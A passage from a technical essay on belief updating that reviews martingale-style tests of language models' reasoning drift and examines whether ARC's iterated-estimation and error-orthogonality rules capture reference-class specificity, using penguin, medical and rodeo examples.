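Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 mostly passed on the shorter continuations, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common on the longer ones. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted, though GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version with invented patients, symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucinations", because a model's predictions change when the only new data are its own outputs. If a company used such a model to fill in the second half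 of a 100-patient trial, the prediction for a patient could depend on whether the model filled in that patient 51st or 100th.

Long continuations are a severe test, though, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. These models are also now old, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar decline in games with hidden information, where models update in a roughly Bayesian way at first and less so as the interaction continues.

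### Reasoning without new evidence

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the regression test to step-by-step reasoning by six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper. GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed in each reasoning step. The Martingale Score is the regression slope, β₁.

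The six models, three subjects and three prompts gave 54 slopes, of which 51 were positive. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each slope covers one step, so the effect may build up over a long chain of reasoning. He and colleagues call this pattern entrenchment, a tendency to reason in favour of the view one already holds. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the overall average. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none of the 18 differed clearly from zero.

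A positive slope doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is biased. Suppose a model moves from 70% to 72% on one group of questions and from 30% to 28% on another, which gives a slope of 0.1. If the answer turns out to be yes for 72% of the first group and 28% of the second, the first estimates were too cautious and the reasoning corrected them. He and colleagues report that forecasting was less accurate in set-ups with slopes further from zero, which supports their interpretation, but they did not establish such a link for paper decisions. The three negative slopes are also puzzling, because all came from paper decisions made under a prompt telling the model to stick to its initial view, which should have made entrenchment stronger.

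### Reasoning with new data

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern when models received new evidence. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 each chose experiments for tasks such as finding a better catalyst or protein, and saw the results after each of ten rounds. A judge model inferred their beliefs from 13,484 reasoning records. On both tests, the models overreacted at every stage, whether or not the prompt included the chemical details. Their beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones.

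Akke and colleagues first had to correct for errors in reading the beliefs. If a judge reads a belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, so even a rational agent seems to overreact. Suppose true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and reading errors a variance of 0.01. Regressing the change between readings on the first reading will then give a rational agent a slope of −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, instead of zero. The errors also add an average of 0.02 to the apparent movement, or squared change in belief, at each step.

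To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues used the belief from one round earlier, whose reading error is unrelated to the errors in the current revision. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, this changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002. The models' overreaction remained after the correction. Random reading errors cannot easily explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found either, because such errors lower the slope.

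The two studies do not contradict each other, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning without new data, while Akke and colleagues studied different models responding to a few noisy results. Neither result supports a general claim that language models revise their estimates too little or too much.

Large revisions can also be correct. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent forecasting whether a price would reach $188 in a given week. The agent found a reported high of $189.33 and answered 98%. It then learned that only prices after the question's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 58%, 47% and finally 45%. These revisions add up to a lot of movement and leave the agent very uncertain, but the first one followed from reading the rules properly.

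### Errors that the tests miss

An estimator can pass the test by ignoring evidence, as the person who ignored the first toss did. One that never updates also passes, because it has no revisions to predict. Errors can also cancel. Someone in the coin example might correctly drop to 0% after a first tail but stay at 25% after a first head. She then moves too little at the first toss and too much at the second, but her total still averages 3/16.

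Each test also misses some errors. The movement test cannot detect errors in revisions that start from 50%, because the factor (2π − 1) is then zero. Someone who always moves from 50% to 75% would pass. The slope test misses a constant bias. In the digit example, an estimator that assumes unknown digits average 7 revises its estimate by −2.5 on average, whatever that estimate was. The slope is therefore zero, and the bias appears only in β₀. For forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* constructs a sequence whose averages pass the usual tests even though the forecast distributions are miscalibrated.

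The choice of questions can create drift. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to one large group of events and 90% to another, and is right about both rates. A researcher then picks a sample from each group in which exactly half the events happened. Once the answers are known, the average belief moves to 50% in both samples, from 10% in the first and 90% in the second. The slope of the revision on the initial forecast is −1, which looks like extreme overreaction, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

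A less deliberate version occurs when many questions depend on the same development. If a technology advances faster than anyone had reason to expect, hundreds of forecasts about it may rise together for years. Those forecasts provide little more evidence about the forecasters than one question would. Augenblick and Rabin widened their margins of error because many people had forecast the same events, but that adjustment cannot show whether the events were typical.

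## Specificity and the two rules compared case by case

Any link between specificity and the two rules, iterated estimation and error orthogonality, has to come from the rules' definitions, because Christiano and colleagues do not present them as a theory of specificity. We can test for a link by adding numbers to the penguin example. Suppose a list contains 1,000 birds, of which 900 fly and 10 are penguins, and no penguin flies. A complicated formula picks out one bird, Tweety, but nobody has yet worked out which bird that is. Let F be 1 if Tweety flies and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 if Tweety is a penguin and 0 otherwise. The smaller argument set, Π′, contains these counts. The larger set, Π, also contains a calculation of whether Tweety is a penguin.

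From the counts alone, the estimate of F should be 90%. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, the estimate should fall to 0. If not, Tweety is one of the 990 other birds, 900 of which fly, so the estimate should rise to 90.9%. The weighted average of the two later estimates is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.909, which is again 90%.

### Neither requirement implies the other

The table compares this response with three others. The last column averages the squared error over all 1,000 birds.

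| Response to the calculation | Estimate for a penguin | Estimate for another bird | Expected drift | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the counts | 0% | 90.9% | 0 | 0.0818 |
| Changes only for penguins | 0% | 90% | −0.9 points | 0.0819 |
| Never changes | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Rises for penguins | 99% | 89.9% | 0 | 0.0917 |

A reasoner who changes her estimate only for penguins obeys specificity, because she lets the penguin rule override the bird rule and applies the bird rule to every other bird. But her expected later estimate is 89.1%, so she can foresee a fall of 0.9 percentage points. A bookmaker can exploit this to win 90 cents from her whether or not Tweety is a penguin. She will pay $90 for a ticket worth $100 if Tweety flies, and 90 cents for a ticket worth $90 if Tweety is a penguin. If Tweety is a penguin, she collects $90 on the second ticket and nothing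 on the first. If not, the second ticket pays nothing and she sells the first back for $90.

By contrast, an estimator that never changes has no expected drift but ignores the exception. So neither specificity nor iterated estimation implies the other. In this example, the drift adds only a hundredth as much squared error, compared with the best response, as never changing does.

Reichenbach's version of specificity is stricter. "Birds other than penguins" is also a narrower class than "birds", and the counts provide a reliable rate for it, so his rule gives 90.9%. If the rule is applied to every possible result, using rates from one consistent set of counts, the estimate has no expected drift. Expected drift can return if the rates come from separate surveys that are inconsistent with each other.

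### How error orthogonality fixes the penguin estimate

Let a be the later estimate of F for a penguin and b the later estimate for any other bird. Iterated estimation gives one equation for these two unknowns:

0.01a + 0.99b = 0.9

Even the perverse response in the last row of the table satisfies it. Error orthogonality gives another equation, provided the estimator recognises a penguin when the calculation reveals one, so that its estimate of P from Π is simply P. Taking P as the second quantity in the rule gives

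G((F − G(F | Π)) · P | Π′) = 0

The product is zero whenever Tweety is not a penguin. When Tweety is one, the later estimate is a. The product therefore equals FP − aP, and by linearity

a = G(FP | Π′) / G(P | Π′)

FP is 1 only if Tweety is a flying penguin, and the counts rule that out. So a is 0/0.01 = 0, and the first equation then gives b = 90.9%. The formula for a is the ordinary definition of conditional probability, with G in place of the probabilities. The two rules together therefore give the answer specificity requires for an estimator that recognises penguins, as long as the estimator estimates expressions containing its own code sensibly and not by a special case.

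This argument does not rule out an estimator that never changes its estimates, because its estimate of P stays at 1% even when Tweety is a penguin. Respect for proofs excludes that estimator, as it did with the digits, because "no penguin flies" and "Tweety is a penguin" together prove that F is 0.

The formula also depends on the estimator's earlier estimates. If Π′ contained no information about whether penguins fly, the presumption of independence would give an estimate of 0.9 × 0.01 for FP, and a would be 90%. An estimator that wrongly estimated that 99% of penguins fly would have a = 99%, and by its own estimates it would satisfy both rules.

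### Nested information

When one argument set contains another, the squared-error result is a reason to prefer the estimate from the larger set. Here the calculation lowers the estimator's expected squared error by about 0.008, which is the expected square of the revision. The rules therefore support using the fact that Tweety is a penguin.

But they compare sets of arguments, while specificity compares arguments within a set. Let A be the argument "Tweety is a bird, and 90% of birds fly", and let B be "Tweety is a penguin, and no penguin flies". The class of penguins lies inside the class of birds, yet neither {A} nor {B} contains the other. The two rules relate each of them to the combined set {A, B} without ranking A against B. What specificity adds is

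G(F | A, B) = G(F | B)

In words, A makes no difference to someone who has B. This is an example of indifference to irrelevant arguments, which Christiano and colleagues required in 2022 but could not define exactly.

In this example, B is effectively a proof, so respect for proofs determines the estimate. Suppose instead that one of the ten penguins flies. Then B proves nothing about Tweety, and the sensible estimate for a penguin is 10%. But an estimator could answer 50%, as a compromise between the two rates, and still satisfy both rules if its earlier estimate of FP was 0.005 instead of 0.001. So the rules constrain the merged estimate only through other estimates that the rules don't fix.

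### Irrelevant detail

Iterated estimation does identify one kind of irrelevant argument. If someone knows that Tweety is a penguin, a further argument that Tweety is a bird can have only one result, so any change it caused in their estimate would be predictable, which the rule forbids. A redundant link in Fahlman's diagrams could cause this mistake.

A ring on the penguin's leg is different, because nobody knows beforehand whether the penguin has one. Suppose again that one penguin in ten flies, and that half of all penguins wear rings. An estimator might raise its estimate to 20% for a ringed penguin and lower it to 0% for an unringed one. The average estimate is still 10%, so iterated estimation allows this.

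Under error orthogonality, the estimate for a ringed penguin must equal the estimated share of penguins that both fly and wear rings, divided by the share that wear rings. Nothing suggests that rings and flying are connected, so the presumption of independence gives (0.1 × 0.5)/0.5, or 10%, and the ring makes no difference. The rules don't determine which details matter, and without the presumption of independence, the share of ringed flyers could be anything from 0 to 10%, and the estimate for a ringed penguin anything from 0 to 20%.

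### Incomparable arguments

Fred belonged to two incomparable classes: people with high cholesterol, 15% of whom develop heart disease, and heavy smokers, 9% of whom do. To see what the rules add, suppose that in a population of 20,000, 2,000 people have high cholesterol, 1,000 smoke heavily and 100 do both. Then 300 of the people with high cholesterol and 90 of the heavy smokers develop heart disease. The 100 people who, like Fred, are in both classes could include from 0 to 90 cases.

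One natural way to combine the two rates assumes that smoking and high cholesterol are independent, both in the whole population and among people with heart disease. Fred's probability is then 0.15 × 0.09 divided by the rate for the whole population, which neither argument includes. If that rate is 5%, both attributes are signs of extra risk, and the answer is 27%. If it is 20%, both are signs of lower risk, and the answer is about 7%. Averaging 15% and 9% would give 12% in either case.

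Iterated estimation links the chosen answer to other estimates. If Fred's group has a rate of 27%, the 1,900 other people with high cholesterol have the remaining 273 cases, a rate of 14.4%, and the 900 other heavy smokers have 63, a rate of 7%. An estimator that chose 12% would need different figures for these groups. The rules make the estimates add up, but they don't select 27% over 12%. They also don't determine which estimate to choose when two arguments overlap, as the partial sums of pairings did.

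Counting can sometimes settle such a case completely. Roth and Tolbert quote Renée Bolinger's version of a legal puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if he is judged as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian, and Roth and Tolbert see no basis for choosing among these classes. But nine scouts and two Canadians add up to eleven, and only ten people paid, so one payer was counted twice. Only Alfred belongs to both groups, so he must have paid.

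But nine scouts and two Canadians paid, and only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he paid. An estimator that respects proofs would have to accept this once it had the argument. If eleven people had paid, the proof would fail and the puzzle would remain.

Roth and Tolbert think the difficulty shrinks when someone makes predictions about many people and can check the outcomes. If two models often disagree by more than 5 percentage points, the people for whom one model predicts the higher probability form a new reference class. The average outcome in that class must differ noticeably from at least one model's average prediction. Correcting that model lowers its squared error, so the corrections cannot continue forever. If the models start with squared errors of at most 0.1, they should agree to within 5 points for 95%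 of people after about 800 corrections, using about 34,000 records. This works for the same reason as multiaccuracy, and it also requires a population of cases with known answers, which someone who has to judge only Fred, or estimate one expression, does not have.

### Thin data

The tuberculosis patient's narrow class had only five men on record, one of whom died. If the death rate in the wider class is 10%, and the true rates in groups as narrow as his average 10% but vary, the best merge is a weighted average of the wide rate and the observed narrow rate. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate of the narrow group's true rate, in percentage points, for two amounts of variation between groups.

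| Estimate | Groups vary by about 4.4 points | Groups vary by about 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the wide class | 4.4 | 15.0 |
| Observed rate in the narrow class | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Best weighted average | 4.2 | 9.2 |

Switching to the observed narrow rate causes no expected drift, because the expected observed rate is also 10% before anyone sees the five records. Iterated estimation therefore allows the switch, even when it triples the typical error. Error orthogonality rules it out, because a high rate among only five men is partly due to chance and therefore suggests that the new estimate is too high. The weighted average removes this correlation between the estimate and its error. After one death in five, it gives about 11% if groups vary little and 16% if they vary a lot.

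Here the rules conflict with a naive preference for the narrowest class. They also improve on Reichenbach's rule by using both rates. But the correct weight depends on how much narrow groups differ from one another, and an estimator can be wrong about this and still satisfy both rules.

In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn tries to derive the narrow class's missing figure from the wide class. In a company of 100 soldiers, 25 are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to the ten-member command unit, in which either two or three are non-commissioned officers. Of the possible groups of ten soldiers from the company with two or three such officers, slightly more have two than three. The expected rate in Bill's unit is therefore just under 25%, which gives the narrow class a precise figure.

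The method treats the command unit as if it were a typical group of ten, which is another presumption of independence. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (2017) objects that Thorn's approach leads to unreasonable probabilities and proposes a Bayesian analysis of the data on the narrow class instead. Williamson's *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (2022) goes further, arguing that the principle of the narrowest reference class itself faces serious difficulties.

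### Whether conditioning is enough

The best argument that the two rules formalize specificity is that specificity is just conditioning on everything one knows, and the rules describe how conditional expectations behave. The random-worlds method supports the first claim. It conditions on everything a reasoner knows, and Bacchus and colleagues prove general theorems about it from which the preference for specific information and the indifference to irrelevant information follow easily. The formula for the penguin estimate supports the second claim, because error orthogonality reproduces conditional probability in that case.

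However, conditioning on all the evidence does not by itself lead to the narrowest class. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of the ten penguins flies, and that Tweety is a penguin. She has no evidence that sets Tweety apart, but she gives Tweety a 50% chance of being the flyer and divides the rest equally among the other nine, at about 5.6% each. Her probabilities add up to 1, and if she always updates by conditionalization, she will satisfy both the law of iterated expectations and the projection law. She also uses all her evidence, but specificity requires her to give Tweety a 10% chance.

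Thorn makes the same point about Carnap's principle of total evidence. People can condition on everything they know, including the rate in the narrow class, and still get a probability different from that rate, depending on their priors. They need a further principle to turn the penguin rate into a probability for Tweety. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, reached a similar view of statistical explanations, which he thought should use the most specific relevant class. He had earlier treated this requirement as a rough substitute for total evidence, but now argued that the two were independent.

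The person in the penguin example treats cases differently even though she cannot tell them apart. Thorn calls a set of probabilities "principled" if it gives the same value to all individuals with the same known properties, and proves that among principled policies, using the rate in the narrowest class gives the greatest total accuracy. This is because if everyone in a class has to receive the same number, the best number is the actual rate in that class. This result holds for squared error and every other proper scoring rule, meaning any measure of accuracy under which people expect to do best by reporting their real probabilities.

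The proof assumes that the rates are known and that the predictions cover every member of the population or members drawn at random. It also fails when accuracy is measured by average absolute error. If 90% of a class fly, predicting 100% for each member gives an average absolute error of 0.10, while predicting 90% gives 0.18. Thorn extends the result to unknown rates by using expected rates, but the accuracy is then only what the reasoner expects, as in the result derived from error orthogonality.

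Equal treatment also links specificity to the older requirements for an estimator. Given a proof that one of ten listed penguins flies, linearity and respect for proofs make the ten estimates add up to 1. If the estimator has no argument that distinguishes the penguins, and it treats them alike, each estimate is 10%. This derivation uses neither iterated estimation nor error orthogonality. In random worlds, the equal treatment comes from weighting all worlds equally.

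Reflection provides a closer parallel. Someone who learns that the rate in Tweety's class is r should give Tweety a probability of r, much as someone who knows her future credence will be r should adopt it now under reflection. If she does not know the rate, her probability should be the expected rate, according to Thorn, just as her present credence should be her expected future credence. But Tweety belongs to many classes with different rates, and specificity determines which rate to use. Under reflection, when it is restricted to people who expect only to learn, a person defers to her better-informed later self. ARC's two rules likewise rank estimates only by which arguments went into them.

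The case against treating the rules as a theory of specificity is therefore stronger. The rules can preserve a sensible judgement about penguins from one estimate to the next, and error orthogonality even corrects the narrowest-class rule when there is little data. But a reasoner who begins with a 50% chance for Tweety can follow both rules indefinitely without learning from them that Tweety is an ordinary penguin.
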